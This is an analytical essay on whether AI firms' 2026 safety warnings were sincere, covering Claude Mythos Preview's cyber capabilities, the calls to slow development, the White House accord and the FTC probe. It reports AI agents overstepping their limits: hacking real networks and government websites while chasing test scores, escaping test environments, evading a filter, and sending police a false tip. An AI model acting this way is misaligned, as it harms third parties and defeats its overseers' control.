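A company's requests when safety and profit conflict would reveal more about its motives. A company lobbying for safety would support audits of its own models, penalties large enough to hurt it, and duties it did not already meet, whereas one seeking an advantage would want the law to copy its existing practices and would prefer costs that do not rise with revenue. Anthropic's record is mixed by these standards. It supported an exemption for smaller companies and opposed a moratorium that would have freed it from state rules, but the law it endorsed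 required little beyond what it was already doing.

As another example, Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. If his account is accurate, that was a real cost. But he also wants the government to keep American AI chips out of China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his China policy as a whole is also consistent with both motives.

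A similar test applies to the industry's side. People who object only to a patchwork of state laws should be willing to accept one strict federal law. Leading the Future's donors would show they wanted uniformity if they supported a national standard with audits and serious penalties, but if they accept preemption only when the federal rules are weaker than California's, they object to regulation itself. Wiener and Rutinel will take their seats in January 2027, and any federal bill they write will give both camps a chance to state their positions publicly.

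## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld as too dangerous

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Giving up sales looks like better evidence of sincerity than a letter to a legislator. But the decision also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and critics soon argued that the company had made it for that reason.

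### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program's code that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit is a working way of abusing it. Anthropic (2026), in *Project Glasswing*, claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

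Developers had already fixed the flaws in the three examples it described. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the third, the model combined several vulnerabilities in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

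Outsiders could check very little else. In Anthropic's own technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and said that publishing the details would therefore have been irresponsible. They admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify. For some of the unpublished findings they posted a digital fingerprint, which would later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had the document in April, though not that the flaw it described was serious.

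The figure of "thousands" also relied partly on extrapolation. Anthropic's security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if that pattern held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sent its reviewers the findings that looked most serious, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the others may have contained more mistakes.

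The clearest comparison with older models was in developing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had turned known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also used the model to get working exploits overnight. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

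Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use the model for defence. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It expected similar models to spread soon and wanted the partners to repair as much software as possible first.

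Anthropic also wrote that its eventual goal was to let customers use models of this class "at scale", once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described Mythos Preview more simply, as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the general public. This description left out the plan for a later release, so that release looked like a reversal when it came.

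### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had withheld a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, but kept back the full version in case people used it to spread fake news, spam and disinformation, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). It first released a small version with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that releasing larger versions in stages gave the company time to study the risks and benefits of each.

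That August, OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it expected to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' research or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Neither did, and in November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version's at 6.72, a difference that OpenAI considered small enough to favour release. The rise over several releases was larger, since a version with 355 million parameters had scored 6.07. Partners had found that people could retrain GPT-2 for misuse, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

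Critics of Anthropic cite GPT-2 because the danger that OpenAI gave as its reason for withholding the model did not appear when it was released. Marcus also points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement before moving to Anthropic. He summed up their method as "scare, hype, release".

The precedent is good evidence that these people had overestimated a danger before, but weaker evidence that they made it up. If a company holds a model back to look for misuse, finds little and then releases it, it has done what it promised. Nine months was also a short time to look, and machine-written spam is hard to identify. By 2023 the DAIR authors were counting a flood of synthetic text among AI's existing harms, although they were writing about more capable models. The fear in 2019 may therefore have been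 premature rather than baseless.

Anthropic's warning was also easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's. OpenAI was predicting how people might behave if they had a convincing text generator. Anthropic was reporting bugs in existing programs, and the developers could confirm or reject each one.

### The accusation of marketing

In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion wrote that fear had turned out to be "the ultimate sales pitch", and that OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 had mainly stirred up curiosity about what it was building. The usual explanation for why frightening customers might work is that danger implies power. Olson's explanation is that a company that talks about its product's dangers may seem honest about everything else. She cited studies going back to the 1940s in which people found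 an argument more persuasive if the speaker admitted its weaknesses.

Olson also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But she called its evidence "unsettling" and conceded that outsiders could hardly judge how much of the warning was scaremongering without seeing the model. She was more confident that executives exaggerated AI's threat to office jobs, where she could compare their predictions with published statistics.

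Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared the company to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to sell a $100 million shelter, but only to customers he chooses. The comparison was wrong about the $100 million, which Anthropic was offering to participants as credit. Once the credit ran out, they would have to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. More seriously, he suggested that a company could use fear to argue that it alone was trustworthy enough to control AI.

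Yann LeCun, who by then had his own AI company, gave a different explanation in a post on X, quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". If he is right, Anthropic believed its warning, which was wrong but not a marketing trick.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic sacrificed. The sceptical essay *Against credulous AI hype* quotes Rob Wiblin, who pointed out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later. A company growing that fast did not need a stunt to find customers, but it could also afford to hold one model back for a while, especially if it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted it. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, because the company set the model's price.

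### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

The most influential technical objection came from AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE tested eight small, cheap models on code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler and much harder to detect. One small open-weight model identified the full problem, another identified part of it, and a third classified the code as sound.

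Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, concluded that the advantage in this work lies more in the system around a model than in the model. He said the main limit of his test was that he had isolated the relevant code in advance. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that the small models had also received hints about what to look for. Anthropic, by contrast, had given Mythos Preview whole programs and asked it to find a flaw.

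Two days after publishing, Fort added an experiment that weakens his case further. A reader had found that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after developers fixed it. Fort then showed six models the repaired code three times each. They wrongly said it was still vulnerable in 12 of the 18 answers, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter because almost all code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also wrongly flags a tenth of the others will produce 1,009 reports. Someone has to check them all, though only about 1% are real. In Fort's test, the small models assessed only one function, which was flawed.

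AISLE's own record is better evidence for Fort's view. Since mid-2025 its system had found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects, and it got its best results with models that weren't Anthropic's. Anthropic's researchers had also earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found with Opus 4.6, all of which turned out to be real. So AI could already find serious vulnerabilities in important software before Mythos Preview existed.

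These results are much less relevant to exploits. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE's report and a second replication both left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building working attacks. That ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model, so the critics had mostly disproved a claim that did not justify the restriction. Anthropic had encouraged the confusion by leading its announcement with the thousands of discoveries.

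### Ahead of the trend, or on it?

Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, was among the first to call the alarm excessive. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off, which removes a barrier that normally keeps an attack on one program from reaching the rest of the computer. He also thought the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he agreed that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security.

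Carlini and colleagues reported one browser attack that got past such barriers, so the objection about sandboxing applies to only some of the results. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argued that progress was incremental by comparing scores on a standard cybersecurity test, on which Mythos Preview got 83.1% and Opus 4.6 got 66.6%. He called this solid progress but not a nightmarish leap. But the share of failed tasks fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and a model that has nearly mastered a test can't improve its score by much.

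In May, Marcus added in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. This is a fair reply to anyone who saw the model as a sudden step towards superintelligence, but Anthropic's warning concerned cybersecurity.

Epoch AI, the research group behind that index, then built a version from about fifteen cybersecurity tests. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Most of the tests measure how well models build exploits, so the result supports Anthropic on that skill but provides little evidence about finding flaws.

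Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of ordinary progress, which would have produced a similar model by about November. Anthropic could cite this as a reason to start repairs at once. A sceptic could answer that the industry was already on course to build such a model, and that one company's announcement was a poor reason to panic.

### What the British tests measured

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models but has none to sell. In April it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,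 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to chance. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had failed every time, so it probably was stronger.

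Two versions of Mythos explain some of the public disagreement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, nearly matching Mythos, and that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. The institute's later post gives GPT-5.5 three successes. Both results were compared with the earlier Mythos, while Anthropic's partners had the stronger version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

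The simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company. They had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute also gave it initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Some readers imagined an amateur shutting down the power grid, which goes well beyond this evidence.

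The institute's measure of progress supports Epoch's finding. The institute estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In February it had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than that trend predicted, though only six of the tasks were long enough to test them properly.

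### What the software's maintainers found

Epoch also collected reports from organisations that used the model on their own code. Mozilla rated the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The company sells security products and was a launch partner, so it had reasons to be enthusiastic.

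The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in their code and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and its developers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. The result therefore suggests that earlier tools had found most of curl's vulnerabilities, and it can't show how the model performs on software that has been checked less thoroughly.

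Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Companies would not invent flaws in their own products to support Anthropic's marketing, so the increase is strong evidence that they found real problems.

Older models might have found many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview on the same budget. Anthropic's credits paid for an enormous search, and OpenAI was funding one too through its Daybreak programme. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. Its skill at building exploits helps here, because a working attack confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

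### Wider release and its consequences

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was admitting about 150 more organisations. A week later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch judged modestly stronger than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Marcus wrote that anyone could now use it "for the right price", nine weeks after Anthropic had called the earlier model too dangerous.

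Marcus acknowledged that Anthropic had added guardrails but treated them as a detail, though the main question is how well they work. If they reliably stop the model from building attacks, Anthropic kept back the dangerous ability and sold the rest, as it had said in April it would. If people can easily get round them, Anthropic either exaggerated the danger in April or ignored it in June. On 6 October Anthropic still offered reduced blocking only to security professionals it had approved, in three tiers of access, so it was still treating the dangerous ability separately from the rest.

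The best-documented benefit is the repair of old flaws in widely used software. Small companies benefit too, because they run the same operating systems and browsers as the launch partners. They need the help, since at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). But the number of flaws found doesn't show how many were fixed, and a fix protects only those who install it. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what the flaw was, then look for machines without the fix.

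Harm from Mythos models is harder to trace. Epoch's review, published two days after Mythos 5 was released, described no criminal attack that used a Mythos model, and Marcus observed that the world had not ended. But two days of sales could not have revealed much, and a company that has been robbed often can't tell whether the criminals used AI. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that AI agents could break into real systems, but did not show that criminals were using Mythos to do so.

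### Why a true claim can still advertise

Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up well, because a government institute and an independent research group both found a large improvement. Its prediction that similar abilities would soon spread also looked sound within weeks, when GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview. The suggestion that finding serious flaws required a restricted frontier model was overstated, as AISLE's earlier discoveries and Anthropic's own results with Opus 4.6 indicate. Some critics overreached too, since "self-delusion" poorly describes a warning that outside tests largely confirmed.

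The accusation that the warning was a sales pitch is still partly plausible, because the delay was short and well publicised. But testers with no model to sell found considerable support for the claim that the model was dangerous. The evidence fits a company that had a real reason for caution and also knew how to benefit from it.

Finding a flaw that experts had missed for 27 years is an excellent demonstration for a company that sells AI to programmers. A bank's head of security who believed the announcement would want Mythos to find the bank's flaws before attackers did, and to have the best available tool for reading code. The credits let likely customers try it for free, and those trials would have backfired if the model had not worked. Anthropic therefore had more to gain from a true warning than from a false one. Its commercial interest is more visible in how it presented the facts.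 It led with thousands of discoveries and left the 198 that its contractors had reviewed to the technical report.

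## The calls to slow AI development in September 2026

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview attacked simulated networks in tests by the British government. That summer, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real networks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also reported that agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In September, Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. The damage was much smaller than the catastrophes AI leaders had warned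 about, but the companies had for a while failed to control systems they were already using. The incidents led many of their employees to ask for a way to slow down.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Amodei signed, along with several other founders of Anthropic. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. The 2023 pause letter's list of prominent signatories had included nobody from OpenAI.

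The statement was brief and did not call for a pause. According to The Decoder, the signatories believed that the companies were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. People with very different views could sign this. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI expected the world to need a slower pace "at some point". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and thought survival depended on a coordinated slowdown.

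Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and called for a pause. Prospect found it odd that a junior employee's resignation caused such a panic, since Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had said similar things years before, and suggested that it was the last straw for a public already uneasy about AI. Coxon offered no new evidence, but the summer's incidents had made such warnings easier to believe.

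Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had argued that AI was moving at lightning speed while political institutions moved very slowly. Now he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He thought that recursive self-improvement, which he defined as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, had become the main source of progress. He proposed three steps:

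1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like an employee's.
2. The companies coordinate with one another on the pace of progress.
3. Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Google DeepMind and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, also supported the call, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

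### Why asking for a joint slowdown is cheap

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented scores that combine profit and safety, two companies score 3 each if both slow down. If both race, each scores 2, because the race is dangerous. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by slowing down.

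In that situation, a company that wants a joint slowdown has a good reason not to start alone. But a company that does not intend to slow down can make the same public appeal, because it does not have to do anything until its competitors agree. The appeal is therefore weak evidence of a company's intentions. The first of Amodei's steps is better evidence, since it takes effect without anyone else's consent. It would also help with the second, because a company that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its competitors are slowing down too, and evaluators inside those companies might be able to tell.

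The example also depends on the score of 4 for winning. An executive who expected the winner to lose control of its own system, and perhaps to kill everyone, would not rate winning so highly. To keep racing, the head of an AI company must think that the danger is fairly small, or that it would be smaller if their own company won. Many of the leaders do say that their own company winning would reduce the danger, which is a convenient belief for them.

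### Who called it alarmism, and who called it too little

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reported that President Trump dismissed the talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a phone call from Trump on stage at a conference and agreed there had been too much alarmism. Huang said companies could choose to pace themselves, but the July letter's signatories had said competition prevented them from doing so.

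"Hoax" is a poor word for incidents that the companies' own records and outside investigators confirmed. It could apply only to the forecasts of extinction, and there are few ways to test those. Trump and Huang also have interests at stake. AI investment has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its largest customers trained fewer models.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the newspaper that the discussion had returned to existential risk while neglecting present dangers, and that armies already use AI systems "to kill people". Military use is still the critics' strongest example. Uncontrolled hacking, which the newspaper also lists as a neglected subject, is a weaker example of distraction, because the hacking incidents were a present harm that gave the calls for a slowdown their force.

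Philip Ball argued in Prospect that the industry had for years been allowed to set the terms of the debate by encouraging a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He did not accuse these men of lying, because he thought they now seemed to believe the myth themselves. His complaint would hold even if they were proved sincere, but it would be weaker if people outside the companies could examine the evidence. METR tried to do so that autumn, with mixed results.

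Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data to investors, saw the calls for caution as a commercial plan. He thought they would please investors before the companies sold shares, and help the largest companies block smaller ones. "They're creating a wall or a moat," he said. This version of the capture charge doesn't depend on a law, because if investors, chipmakers and cloud companies believe the largest companies are the safest bet, they will give those companies the money and computing power that smaller ones also need.

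Rolfes offered no documents to support his theory, but it does predict that smaller developers would find it harder to raise money as the warnings spread. The theory has two weaknesses. First, the warnings followed failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and an investor who wants safety has little reason to choose a company whose agents have hacked government websites. Second, the plan would work only as long as nobody slowed down. If OpenAI stopped improving its models for six months, a competitor a year behind could halve the gap. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it also applied to the companies behind them.

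Two former officials criticised the remedy. Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that AI has no universal testing standards like those for restaurants or aviation. Conrad Stosz once led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small federal agency that tests some companies' models. He observed that the companies were promising to write their own auditing terms and choose their own auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from CAISI. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules days before Amodei's essay, but a national law could still let each company pick its auditor. Stosz's current employer, Transluce, could gain if companies admitted more evaluators, but he was unsure what an "embedded" evaluator would be allowed to investigate and whether the arrangement would damage an evaluator's independence.

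Daniel Kokotajlo, who had advised Coxon before the resignation, thought the danger was real and the response too weak. He told the newspaper that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an AP-NORC poll showing that some of this will existed. In the poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. Scott Alexander's October defence of the companies' sincerity does not rebut Kokotajlo's criticism, because an honest executive can also calm the public with promises that turn out to be too small.

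### What the companies did

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September the company paused again, this time halting other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web access. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

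On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. The release did not break any promise. Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, and the company had trained the model before his essay appeared. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had also evaluated it before its release. But training also continued. METR later learned of three unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

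Anthropic had also weakened its main promise to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards it would need before building more capable models and committed it to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

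Kaplan's reasoning fits the prisoner's dilemma. But the 2023 promise was valuable as evidence because keeping it could have hurt Anthropic badly when competitors were close. The new policy lets the company keep going in that situation. Tech Trenches, a personal blog hostile to the company, notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and at $380 billion when it withdrew it. The blog does not claim that the money caused the change.

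Anthropic's use of computing power is another way to compare its words with its deeds. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share was about 12% within the research that AI itself drives. Anthropic called both figures conservative and pointed out that some safety research needs people more than computers. Even if the overall share were twice as high, nearly nine tenths of the computing power would still have gone to other research.

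Coxon's resignation was the most costly sign of sincerity that autumn, since he gave up shares that were probably worth millions. Among the companies' actions, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. OpenAI lost sales while competitors were releasing new models, and a newspaper revealed the decision, so it was poorly suited to publicity. The decision still has an ordinary explanation, because few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI would have had to answer for the damage. The training pauses also delayed OpenAI's work, but any company whose software had broken into other people's systems would have had legal reasons to stop and repair it. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but much weaker evidence that it fears extinction.

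Amodei's essay required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic, apart from the promise to admit evaluators, who may publish embarrassing findings. A delay in training may be better evidence that the company takes its warnings seriously. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, while it was racing to meet demand for Claude. If the company had wanted praise for the delay, it would probably have announced it sooner. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the delay lasted and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to start on time.

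### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor for each company and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

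The accord does not require anyone to slow AI development, which helps explain how a president who called the danger a hoax and a chip seller who complained of alarmism could both sign it. It advances Amodei's first step more than his second, because an outside auditor resembles an embedded evaluator. However, an auditor who visits once a year would see much less. A company that chose a lenient auditor would risk only its reputation.

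Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work and to talk to the industry, consumers and public interest groups. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* judged that the group seemed more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. The accord supports Kokotajlo's fear when compared with what Coxon had asked for a few weeks earlier. It was still a small step towards outside checks, because in the previous year the White House had mainly been trying to remove state AI laws.

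### What the Federal Trade Commission is investigating

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer over the risk that their products pose to consumers. CBS News reported two weeks later that the agency had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents about possible violations of consumer protection law, including records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*, each demand ran to 50 pages, and by late October the agency also wanted testimony from executives of Anthropic and some other companies. These steps do not mean that the agency has found a violation.

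The demands also cover marketing material, so the investigation could produce evidence that outsiders have never had on whether the warnings are a sales pitch. Internal messages might show whether executives believed a warning when they approved it, or discussed how it would affect sales. The agency is more likely to look for companies that understated the danger, though, because deception cases usually concern sellers who hide a danger or claim safeguards they do not have. A company that told customers its agents were secure would have more to explain than one that told them AI was frightening. The investigation could also give the White House accord some indirect force, because the FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception.

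Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, also under consumer protection laws. Investigators got more material that month when Anthropic's models tried to get into websites at several levels of government and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

### Could competitors legally agree to slow down?

OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. Such an agreement would raise a serious problem under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers benefit when companies compete to improve their products, and a pause would reduce that competition. A slowdown would also save the companies money. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according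 to The Indian Express. At that rate, a cut of one tenth would save it about $1.8 billion a year.

A good motive might not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not excuse an agreement by claiming that competition was unsafe. Companies that agreed to develop AI more slowly because the race is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

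There are other legal routes to a slowdown. American courts let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so the employees' request to the government in July carried little antitrust risk. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down. Congress could order a slowdown or exempt a narrow agreement from the Sherman Act. Agreements on common safety tests are usually easier to defend than a general promise to go slower, because they restrict less. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a similar scheme in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and each failed test triggers a pause. Unlike a promise to improve models at half speed, such a pause would have a specific reason and an end that outsiders could check.

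The companies have a real legal reason to involve the government, but it also suits them. As long as the government refuses, they can say they wanted to slow down and were not allowed to. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down could ask Congress for a specific exemption, with conditions that it would find burdensome.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the first detailed outside study of how fast an AI company was improving its models. At Anthropic's invitation, four METR researchers worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October, a period that included the publication of Amodei's essay. They saw the scores of unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

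METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

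METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress rose from 100 units a year to 200, AI would account for 80 of the additional 100. People still direct the work. According to Anthropic's own index, published in September, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February.

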